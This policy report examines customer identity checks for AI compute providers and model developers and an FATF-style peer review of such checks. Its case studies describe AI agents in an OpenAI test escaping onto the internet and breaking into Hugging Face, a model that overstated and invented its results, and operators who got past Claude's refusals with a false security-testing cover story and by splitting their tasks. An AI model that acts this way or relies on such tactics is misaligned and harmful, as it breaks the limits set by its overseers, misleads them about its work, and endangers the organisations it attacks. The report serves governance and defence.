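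The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on the companies that develop and use AI models. A developer whose training run exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, but the Act does not require the data centre that supplied the chips to identify the developer. Britain does not appear to require this of data centres either.

### Rules against rivals and rules against attackers

Some of the rules are meant to keep computing power away from rival states, while others are meant to identify dangerous customers from any country.

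| Rule | Status | Customers the provider must identify | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US identity-check proposal (2024) | Not final | Foreign customers of any nationality | Identify attackers |
| US rule on chip sales to China (January 2026) | In force | Remote users of the chips sold | Keep chips from the military and other prohibited users |
| US rule on remote access (November 2026) | In force | Customers with owners in Macau or a listed country | Deny computing to rivals |
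| India's CERT-In order (2022) | In force | All customers | Identify attackers |
| China's counter-terrorism and anti-fraud laws | In force | All customers | Identify criminals and terrorists |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Customers able to train the largest models | Prevent and trace severe harm from AI |

The aims partly overlap. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS justified the November rule partly by the risk of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which an attacker of any nationality could carry out. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcoming the rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race".

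The November rule could still help with a broader scheme, because it gives data centres a commercial reason to trace their customers' owners and gives suppliers a reason to ask for proof. Once a data centre has collected this information, a government could require it to keep the same records on every large customer at a modest extra cost. It would be harder to make the data centre look into customers whose owners raise no concern.

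If a French attacker rented 100 chips from a provider in Mumbai, the provider would have to validate his name and address and record his stated purpose. A provider in Lyon might ask only for his billing details and a payment card. Neither would have to find out what he was running on the chips.

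## Would customer checks catch an AI-enabled attacker?

Checks on customers who rent AI chips in bulk would probably miss most attackers. In the cases that AI companies have published, attackers mostly used a finished model through an account and needed no AI chips of their own. Checks by the company that runs the model would be more likely to catch them, and at least one developer now verifies customers who want help with sensitive work. But attackers have evaded ordinary account controls with stolen keys, false identities and resellers, and nobody checks a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

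### Four ways to get help from AI

An attacker could train a model, adapt an existing one, use a model that its developer hosts, or download an open-weight model and run it. The table assumes H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed.

| Route | Computing the attacker needs | Would a compute provider meet the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | About 10^26 operations for one of the most powerful, or 29,000 chips for 100 days; far less for a narrow one | Yes, unless the attacker owns the chips |
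| Adapt an existing model | Perhaps 2 × 10^21 operations, or eight chips for a week | Only as one of many small customers |
| Use a hosted model | A laptop and an account | No, because the provider's customer is the model developer |
| Run an open-weight model | One server with about eight chips, or a good PC for small models | Only if the attacker rents the server |

The figure for adapting a model is only an illustration, since such jobs vary widely in size.

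Compute thresholds suit the first route, but few attackers would choose it, because training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more and would make the attacker one of a provider's largest customers. A narrow model is much cheaper. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on users the AI company banned, describes a Russia-based team that set out to build a swarm of attack drones. The team rented a machine with graphics chips and trained a model on combat footage from Ukraine to tell enemy targets from friendly ones. Anthropic thinks the team's members were freelancers, and eight of the nine accounts it traced to them did only ordinary civilian work. A provider that checked them would have found a small software team placing a small order. The November export rule covers Russian companies, but it applies only to hundreds of chips or more.

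Fine-tuning a model means continuing its training on a limited set of new examples. An attacker can use this to teach the model a specialised subject, or to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists fine-tuning among the ways to get a capable model without crossing a training threshold. Developers can also reuse parts of existing models, or use more computing when the model runs, for instance by having it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more computing when it runs. At the speeds in the table, that training would take 290 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000. The European and former American thresholds count only training, so neither would include the extra computing.

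A user of a hosted model sends requests over the internet, and the developer's chips process them. The compute provider's customer is the developer, which is large and well known, and the provider has no dealings with the user.

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own server, no firm has a customer to check, as with a self-held crypto wallet. In October 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha released a 78-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, according to Avis (2026) in the AI newsletter *Papers at the Front Door*. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 156 gigabytes, so it fits in the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory on a server with eight H100s. The security company Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a state-backed North Korean hacking group, has experimented with models on its own machines. Anthropic banned a China-based user who was designing software to suppress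 air defences and who used Anthropic's model alongside another running on an internal network.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude, its AI model, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a handful of the attempts succeeded.

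The hackers built a system around Claude Code, a version of the model that can write and run programs. The system divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its results.

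Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences, and each small job looked legitimate on its own. The sustained pace of the attack, which peaked at several operations a second, exposed them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them, and informed authorities and some of the victims.

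A check by a compute provider would have identified only Anthropic, its customer. A check by Anthropic might have done more. The operators told their cover story to the model, which had no way to verify it, whereas a company can ask for a firm's registration and telephone its clients. A state-backed group could still set up a real security firm as a front, as the shell-company experiments suggest, but that would take more time and leave a trail.

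Outsiders cannot easily confirm Anthropic's account, because Anthropic holds the logs. The account does include some unflattering details about Anthropic's own product. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

Anthropic usually finds AI-enabled attackers by their activity. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it identified through automated safeguards and its own investigations. A bank's transaction monitoring also looks at customers' activity, but a bank sees only the payment, while a model developer can read the user's requests.

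### Where compute providers do meet attackers

Some attackers are customers of compute providers, but they often rent cheap, ordinary servers with no AI chips. One French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. The Russian drone team, and a researcher who used Claude to plan bird flu experiments, routed their traffic through rented servers to hide which country they were in.

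India's order to identify every cloud customer would cover rentals like these, as would the unfinished American proposal on foreign cloud customers, but rules that apply only to rentals of hundreds of chips or more would not. Even a rule with no minimum size could be evaded, since the French-speaking hacker also sold stolen payment-card details and could have rented servers in a victim's name.

Attackers also combine free tools with commercial models. In September 2026 an attacker stole data on about 68,000 people from seven South Korean financial firms. Avis, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that he used ARTEX, a free Chinese hacking tool, together with commercial models that included Claude Code. Investigators found him because he had left his files open on the internet, and Avis concludes that an identity register would have done no better. That may be true of finding him,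 but CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that he is a particular 26-year-old in Guangdong. A verified name on a paid account could have raised or lowered that confidence. The name could equally have been a reseller's, because Anthropic does not offer its service in China.

### The breach with no customer

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

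OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, run without some of the protections that its public products have. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way onto the internet, left messages for each other on an improvised board, and went looking for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face's servers partly because they wrongly believed that the test required more than the answers they had already found. No person told them to break in, so the breach was an accident, not an AI-enabled attack.

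The agents ran at OpenAI, where there was no customer to check. Customer checks would have done little elsewhere either. The agents used 14 Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. They also took over a program that somebody was running on Modal, an AI cloud company, and used it as a base for later attacks. Even a perfect identity check would have given Modal only the victim's name. Egan and Heim had proposed identity checks partly in case an AI system tried to rent computing for itself, but these agents took over computing that somebody else had already rented.

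OpenAI points to a different safeguard, its software for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The software was not running on the test, and OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agents had left their first message on 12 May, so outside confirmation is weaker for the two months in which OpenAI missed the warning signs.

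### What is known about help with biology

Many governments and AI companies worry that AI could help people without training make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this concern in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

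Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures, and they had to work out which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

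The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect on the main measure. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range is compatible with no benefit but makes a very large one unlikely. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

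The gap was much wider on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. AI in 2025 seems to have been much better at supplying knowledge than at helping beginners through practical work.

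Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer be sure of this for its current models. It published five cases from 2026 in which scientists used Claude for work on viruses or toxins that could serve either medicine or weapons, though it doesn't claim any of them intended harm. In one case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

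Unlike the trial's novices, these users were working scientists, several of them supported by their governments. A rigorous identity check would have confirmed that each was a real person at a real laboratory. The developer would then have to decide whether to assist the laboratory with the experiment, and proof of identity would not help it decide.

### How long the lead of closed models lasts

Checks on hosted models matter less if an attacker can download a model nearly as good, but some attackers evidently think they can't. The scientists' suppliers went to considerable trouble to reach American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service, and the Korean bank hacker used a commercial model alongside his free tool.

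The lead may not last long. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many other models, including open ones, would "soon" match the abilities its agents had shown at Hugging Face, though it gave no date. Competitors can also catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on a better model's answers. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to improve Alibaba's Qwen models, many of which anyone can download. Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing rivals of copying, and only it has the records. If Anthropic is right, its own products are helping to narrow the gap, and its safeguards do not carry over to the copies.

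A developer's customer checks protect against a given ability only until an open-weight model has it, because people can use that model without an account. If open models trailed closed ones by a year, a dangerous skill that appeared in a closed model in October 2026 would be available in an open one by October 2027. Software companies could still use that year to fix the weaknesses that the closed model finds.

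### Checks by model developers

Developers already check some customers before giving them sensitive help. Anthropic's ordinary models block most security work, but since 6 October 2026 organisations that need it have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, Avis reports. Anthropic verifies every applicant and requires those it accepts to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. It reviews applications for the highest level with the US government.

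Anthropic has concluded that advanced biology needs something similar. Its filters blocked high-risk work on dangerous viruses fairly reliably, and the bird flu researcher was limited to two of its weaker models. The filters mostly let the toxin research through, because the same request could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic argues that a filter cannot reliably work out a user's intent, and that the most advanced help is safe to offer only to verified users whose activity is recorded.

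Unlike checks by compute providers, checks by AI developers apply even to a user with only a laptop, and depend on what the user asks for rather than how many chips they rent. A developer can also refuse one request and answer the next, whereas a compute provider normally has to cut off the whole account. In the espionage campaign, the developer could have required the operators to prove they worked for security firms before Claude did any of the technical work.

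The main weakness of customer checks is that the account holder may not be the user. Hackers described in Anthropic's report used one stolen access key for about three weeks. In a biology case, a platform resold access to dozens of researchers, some with military links. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used services that delete conversations immediately, which left Anthropic with less to investigate. Banks have the same difficulty identifying the beneficial owner of a company, as do crypto exchanges when customers secretly trade for others.

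In the Alibaba case, Anthropic found a pool of nearly 5,000 false accounts opened with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When it banned them, the traffic moved to a second pool. These accounts had passed only ordinary sign-up, which is far easier than joining a programme that verifies each organisation.

Stricter checks for every user would be expensive. Ansari notes that checks on training involve a few identifiable customers who book computing for weeks, while hosted models receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. Monitoring individual requests is also much more intrusive than counting chips. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself.

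To find attackers who run open-weight models on rented servers, a cloud company would have to check the identity of every customer who rents even a single eight-chip machine. That would cover many more customers than Egan and Heim's plan would have.

### The case against broad checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that governments should be very sceptical of proposals to make AI companies check their customers. It imagines a rule requiring AI developers to question and monitor every business customer that does "cyber-related" work.

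Cato's first objection is that nobody could draw the line between suspicious and legitimate work. Testing a client's defences, looking for flaws in software and installing routine updates could all count as suspicious. A developer facing penalties for missing a dangerous customer would therefore report every doubtful one, and officials would receive more reports of lower quality. Cato cites banking, where it counts $59 billion in compliance costs and 28 million reports in a single year, and 275 resulting investigations by the IRS. The IRS figure leaves out any use that the FBI or other police made of the reports. But American banks have a strong incentive to over-report, and AI companies under a similar rule would probably over-report too.

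The second objection is that criminals can evade the checks. Cato describes a security tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang who type the same request to map a network. The developer cannot tell them apart without knowing who they are, and if it asks, the tester will answer truthfully and the criminal will lie. Criminals can also divide their work among several accounts and developers, or switch to an open-weight model, which Cato thinks is cheaper and harder to detect than splitting bank deposits.

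Cato also worries about the records. A developer's files on thousands of companies would show which systems each one was testing and where the weak points were, so a thief or a disloyal employee could use them as a list of targets. Cato adds that researchers and journalists who ask how attacks work might stop asking if the government could read their questions, or might move to foreign and open-weight models whose use no American company can monitor. It also argues that the burden would fall most heavily on small firms, protecting the largest AI companies from competition.

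Cato accepts checks in some cases, especially when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. This is close to what Anthropic does, and it answers much of the first objection, because a developer that verifies only customers who ask it to lift a block does not have to question everyone who works in computer security. But someone still has to decide what the model blocks, and if it blocks too much, ordinary security staff will need verification to do their jobs.

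Cato's hospital example also partly supports identity checks. If two requests are identical, a developer can tell them apart only by information about the people who sent them. The developer can check that information by asking the hospital whether it hired the tester. The ransomware gang would then need a hospital willing to vouch for it, or a stolen account at a real security firm.

Checks may deter some attackers, but the evidence is thin and comes mostly from filters rather than customer checks. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable widely available model, and gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which its staff considered less well protected. One developer's precautions can lead an attacker to switch to another developer,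 so their benefit depends on how many developers take similar ones.

Records could be most useful after an attack, as they were when the FBI traced the hijackers' helper in Dubai. A developer with verified names and stored requests could show investigators what an attacker had asked for, and possibly who else had used the same account. Storing those requests conflicts with Cato's concern about sensitive files, because a thief would want them too.

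Developers could reduce the conflict by keeping identity records for years and deleting most requests sooner. Cato imagines a rule that would keep request logs for at least 30 days, and fears that governments would want five years, as in banking. Thirty days would have been long enough for Anthropic's ten-day investigation in 2025, but not for investigators who had to reconstruct several months of preparation.

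## How would peer review of compute checks work, and what would enforce it?

An international body could review countries' checks on compute customers much as the FATF reviews their checks on bank customers. Researchers have proposed several versions since 2023, but no government has built one. Assessors could do much of the review without seeing any customer's code. Enforcement would be harder to copy because it would depend on countries with weak checks fearing the loss of their supply of advanced chips, which a few companies sell under a few governments' licences. That threat could hurt more than the FATF's grey-listing, but it would work slowly and depend heavily on the United States.

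### What the proposals borrow from the FATF

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible international bodies, one of which resembles the FATF. This Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues compare ways of monitoring by how intrusive they are. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries report on themselves. The FATF and the international bodies for aviation and shipping go further by checking whether a country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The most intrusive option would send inspectors to large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends them to nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

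Ho and colleagues say little about who would do the assessing, how the body would grade countries or whether it would publish a list. To explain why countries would take part, they note that many non-members adopt FATF standards because they think doing so is in their own interest. Morse's finding that listed countries changed their laws faster suggests that self-interest alone was not always enough. Ho and colleagues also suggest giving access to computing power or advanced AI only to countries that take part.

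The most detailed plan comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Two of its twelve authors worked for Microsoft, one of the largest compute providers. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, and would probably judge whether a country's regulation achieves defined outcomes, as the FATF does with its 11. Among other things, each certified country might have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. An operator would have to:

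- account for the chips it bought
- protect its customers' models against theft
- refuse to serve AI companies or projects that lacked their own licence
- report customers who trained the most powerful models or used them for high-risk purposes

The plan's example threshold for licensing a model is 10^24 operations. The start-up with 1,000 H100s would cross that threshold in about a month at 40% of full speed, so this plan would cover much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's.

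Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade laws a condition of certification. Normally, a government that punishes a rule-breaker bears the burden while others share the benefit, so each waits for another to act. If the penalties were already in its trade law, a government would need political effort to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues admit that if a major economy left, others might follow and the arrangement could unravel.

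The FATF lists 21 jurisdictions and leaves the rest alone, whereas under certification every country would start uncertified and have to qualify. The FATF adopted only nine reports in the first year of its current round, so a new organisation could not certify most of the world quickly. Certification would therefore shut out many countries that had done nothing wrong but were still waiting to be assessed. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major players. A body concerned only with compute could start with the countries that host large data centres.

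The import ban looks like the least practical part. A customs officer can't tell whether a carmaker designed a door with a model trained in an uncertified country, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* focuses more on how the FATF grew. Shankar wrote it for the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit whose members include Amazon Web Services. The G7 created the FATF, which now includes China. In 2023 the G7 also launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. China is not part of the Hiroshima process, but Shankar thinks the process could expand as the FATF did. National AI safety institutes would have a role like that of financial intelligence units, and regional bodies would adapt the standards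 locally.

Shankar doubts that grey-listing would transfer easily. The G7 might instead limit access to advanced AI or cloud services in countries where their use was risky, but its members would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. That penalty would work against a country that rents its computing from abroad, but would do little to one that hosts large data centres and sells their capacity to foreigners. Customer checks matter most in the second kind of country.

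The proposals from 2025 draw more on arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop training runs above a threshold. It would combine limits built into the chips, a global chip registry, customer checks on compute buyers, and export controls. Its main models are the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate export controls. It takes only a general sequence from the anti-money-laundering regime, among others: making rules, enforcing them and verifying the results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) would have developers submit very large training runs to an independent risk assessor beforehand. An agency modelled on the IAEA would harmonise national rules, and its auditors might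 eventually enter data centres.

Ansari found that international proposals of this kind depend on technology that is not ready, such as chips that reliably meter their own use. The main practical argument for beginning with the FATF's model is that customer checks need much less technology, since a provider can start with a company register and its own billing records.

In a later paper on governing AI models in use, Ansari compares the FATF's system with medicine monitoring and aviation safety reporting, and judges the FATF's system the closest parallel. Customers can move their money abroad or into crypto, and Ansari argues that the system survives this only because governments built the FATF, mutual evaluations and the Egmont Group. This fits Egan and Heim's expectation that some compute customers would move abroad if only the United States checked them.

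### The system part by part

The table sets each part of the FATF's system beside a version for compute providers.

| Part | FATF version | Compute version | Does anything like it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 Recommendations, which members adopt by consensus | Minimum checks on customers above an agreed threshold | Only national rules, such as those of India and the United States |
| National supervisor | A regulator that inspects and fines banks | An agency that licenses data centres and inspects their customer files | In part: BIS enforces an export rule with a narrower aim |
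| Reports | Suspicious transaction reports to a financial intelligence unit | Suspicious computing reports to a unit with engineers and investigators | No |
| Peer assessors | Five or six experts, mostly officials from other countries | Lawyers, investigators and engineers from other countries | No |
| Ratings | 40 grades for laws and 11 for results | Grades for the law and for how well providers know their large customers | Only unofficial ones |
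| List | Grey and black lists, which the plenary decides | A public list of countries with weak checks | Only one government's: BIS names five countries for diversion risk |
| Consequence | Banks and investors ask more, charge more or leave | Chip suppliers and licensing governments delay or refuse sales | Yes, but under export law and not after a review |

The nearest thing to the FATF's ratings comes from researchers: *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts governments' rules on AI agents into tiers from S, the best, to D. It also covers whether a country has the means to enforce its rules on foreign AI services and cooperate with other regulators. Its evidence comes from public searches, which can show that a country has signed an agreement but reveal little about whether its officials ever used it. The FATF's assessors spend two weeks or more in a country partly for that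 reason.

Private auditors might do some of the inspecting. National accreditation bodies approve auditors and laboratories, and recognise each other's approvals through two networks, IAF and ILAC. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), these networks could support mutual recognition of AI certificates but would first have to extend their work to AI. A server maker in Taiwan could then rely on an audit of a data centre in Brazil without repeating it. But the data centre would normally pay the auditor, so a national supervisor would still have to check some of the audits.

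The role of peer assessor may be the hardest to staff. Nearly every country has banking supervisors, but few governments employ people who have run a cluster of 10,000 chips, and most people with that experience work for the companies under review. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor data centres in small countries that ask it to, while those countries impose any penalties themselves. A poor country would then not have to build a technical agency. However, the organisation would be grading countries partly on its own monitoring, so it would need to keep monitoring and grading well separated.

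### An imaginary country under review

Suppose Corland, an invented country with cheap hydropower, hosts data centres with 200,000 H100s. Its providers ask customers for a billing address and a payment method. Under an international standard that Corland has endorsed, providers should identify the beneficial owner of any customer who rents 1,000 chips or more. If the review followed the FATF's timetable, it would go roughly as follows.

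Seven months before the visit, Corland sends its laws and an account of the risks it faces. Five assessors then arrive, including two engineers and a police investigator. They choose 40 large customers from the providers' billing records and ask who owns each. The files name an owner for 14 of them. One provider cannot say who uses 12,000 of its chips, because it rents them to a reseller that keeps its own customers secret.

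The assessors grade Corland's law non-compliant and its results low. Corland disputes both drafts of the report but persuades few delegations. The plenary adopts the report about seven months after the visit, and Corland has a year to improve. Its parliament passes a good law after nine months, but the new supervisor has four staff and has not yet inspected a provider, so the plenary puts Corland on the public list.

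By the time of the listing, more than two years have passed since Corland sent in its documents. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper every two years. A model that cost $50 million to train when the review began would now cost about $5 million, and many more customers could afford it. A compute body would probably need a shorter timetable and a threshold it could change between reviews.

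Corland's action plan requires it to hire inspectors, collect accurate ownership data and make providers report suspicious customers. The FATF made similar demands of two real countries, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, when it gray-listed them in February 2026. It called for stronger supervision, better suspicious transaction reports and more accurate information on owners, according to MoneyLaundering.com's *FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea* (2026).

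Meanwhile, Corland's largest data-centre company has ordered 100,000 newer chips. The server maker won't ship them without evidence on every large customer, and the export licence takes months longer than usual. A foreign cloud company decides to build its next site in a neighbouring country. Operators that opposed the new law start lobbying for a bigger supervisor. Two years later, assessors return, check the files of another 40 customers and find an owner on file for 37. The plenary removes Corland from the list, as the real FATF removed Algeria and Namibia in June 2026 after successful visits.

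Most of this follows steps the FATF has taken many times. The chip delays are the exception, and without them Corland's operators would have had much less reason to change sides.

### Chips in place of dollar accounts

After a country is grey-listed, thousands of banks decide separately whether to keep accounts such as the Nairobi bank's dollar account in New York. The FATF does not have to organise them, and no finance minister can persuade them all. A data centre needs advanced chips from abroad rather than an account of this kind, and it has to keep buying chips because customers want the newest ones.

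Very few companies sell them. The shipment and ownership figures in the table below are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) reports the shipment figures, and Epoch AI publishes the ownership figures itself. The cloud shares come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The manufacturing share comes from International Business Times Australia's *10 Best AI Chip Makers in 2026* (2026), which cites no source for it.

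| Market | Largest companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power shipped, April to June 2026 | Nvidia | 62.5% |
| | Google | 25.4% |
| AI computing power owned, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 71% |
| Cloud infrastructure sales, July to September 2026 | Amazon | 26% |
| | Microsoft | 19% |
| | Google | 16% |
| Most advanced chip manufacturing, early 2026 | TSMC | Nearly 90% |

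The figures are rough. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of the likely range for a chip's sales is typically twice the low end, and the data cover only the five largest chip designers. Only about a third of cloud sales are AI services, so the cloud shares are an inexact guide to who rents out AI chips.

Nvidia and its main competitors also depend on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing and SK Hynix in South Korea for memory, according to Hindustan Times. A few governments acting together could therefore stop nearly all sales of advanced chips to a country. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of chips or chip-making equipment to China, as Ho and colleagues point out.

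Chip makers have a weaker motive than banks to drop a doubtful customer. A bank may earn less from the Nairobi bank's account than it spends on checks, but a chip maker earns a great deal from a data centre that wants 100,000 chips. Chip makers would therefore probably keep selling to listed countries unless the law made it risky.

Export law could supply that risk. British law already ties enhanced checks to the FATF's black list, and a government could tie its chip rules to a compute list in the same way. The November rule could be used for this, because it already requires a supplier to presume a prohibited use if a data centre can't show how it checks customers. If BIS also treated a listed location as a warning sign, every server maker would question Corland's data centres more closely, without a new government decision on each order. That would recreate some of the private caution that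 grey-listing depends on.

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and each can apply its head office's customer checks at every site, whatever the local law requires. If they did, countries with weak rules would matter mainly because of their local operators and smaller AI specialists. The specialists are growing. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, at 2% of the cloud market and SpaceX/xAI at 3%, while Amazon's share fell by three points in a year.

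### Limits of a chip cut-off

A data centre that loses its chip supplier can keep using the chips it has, whereas a bank that loses its dollar account can no longer make dollar payments through it. Epoch AI notes that AI chips generally last several years, and that many sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Corland's 200,000 H100s would keep running for whoever rented them, including customers nobody had identified.

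The commercial pressure would still build fairly quickly, because the world's stock of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI says that the last two years' shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing power. If that majority were 80%, a country that received no chips for two years would fall to a fifth of its former share of the world total. Its operators would lose the customers who want the newest chips, but they could still serve an attacker who needs only eight old ones.

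A listed country might also look for another supplier. More companies are selling AI chips, but AMD and Google, which now sells its own to other data-centre operators, are American and subject to the same licences as Nvidia. China is the real alternative. If the analysts' forecast reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* is correct, China itself would have little to fear from a cut-off. But Chinese chips do not yet appear to be an option for other countries. In April, Epoch AI (2026) counted all of Huawei's AI chips as belonging to Chinese customers, since it had no evidence of significant sales abroad. Such sales could grow, and threats to withhold American chips would give other countries a reason to encourage them.

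A licence decision also differs from a peer judgement in who makes it and why. The FATF's plenary lists a country on the basis of published grades and gives it a plan for getting off the list, whereas the US Commerce Department named its five countries on its own assessment. Besides restricting imports from countries that tolerate evasion, the department may add foreign organisations to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, according to The Vanguard USA. An international body could not take over these decisions, because governments control exports. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), even the IAEA relies on states and on groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group for export controls, and a compute body would depend on them too.

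This could break the link between reform and reward. Suppose the plenary took Corland off the list, but Washington kept refusing licences because some of Corland's customers were Chinese. Corland's operators would have paid for stricter checks and received nothing, and the next country on the list would have less reason to reform. Trager and colleagues' plan does not rule this out, because it treats certification as necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. Washington might also keep supplying an ally that the plenary had listed. To make the list credible, the governments that license chips would have to promise in advance that listing a country would make licences harder to get and that removing it would make them easier.

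Enforcement would be hardest against the United States, which accounts for 44% of the cloud market, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). The November rule leaves out data centres in the country, and assessors who applied Corland's standard to Virginia might well give it a poor grade. Taiwan or the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chips or machines, but carrying out the threat would do them great harm, and no other government controls Nvidia's sales. The FATF's lists don't include any large Western economies either, although the FATF does at least publish its assessments of them.

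### What assessors could see without seeing customers' work

Governments and companies would worry that foreign assessors might learn secrets about AI development. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose that a national regulator inspect data centres and AI developers, while the international organisation assesses only the regulator. They describe the regulator as a "firewall" between the companies and foreign officials.

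Customer checks suit peer review better than most AI rules do, because they concern who the customer is. Assessors could read the law, count the supervisor's inspections and fines, and ask the supervisor for a sample of identity files with the project descriptions removed. They could also send test customers to providers, as Findley and his colleagues did with company-formation firms and banks. A researcher posing as the agent of an anonymous company could ask a provider for 1,000 chips and see whether the provider asked who owned the company.

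Chip records offer a stronger test. Corland's import records show 200,000 H100s. Its providers' books show 150,000 rented to customers they can name, 30,000 in their own use and 8,000 idle or under repair. That leaves 12,000 chips without a known user, a gap that could have led the assessors to the reseller. The US Treasury caught the Massachusetts banks with a similar comparison of cash. The chip comparison works only if somebody keeps an independent count, so Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry that gives each chip a unique number.

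Some secrets would remain at risk, because even a list of large customers could reveal when a company was training its next model. Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA, which limits intelligence about countries' nuclear programmes to a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes leaks. Governments can also brief its director general privately. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to help, but think countries with leading AI companies will still sometimes refuse to share information.

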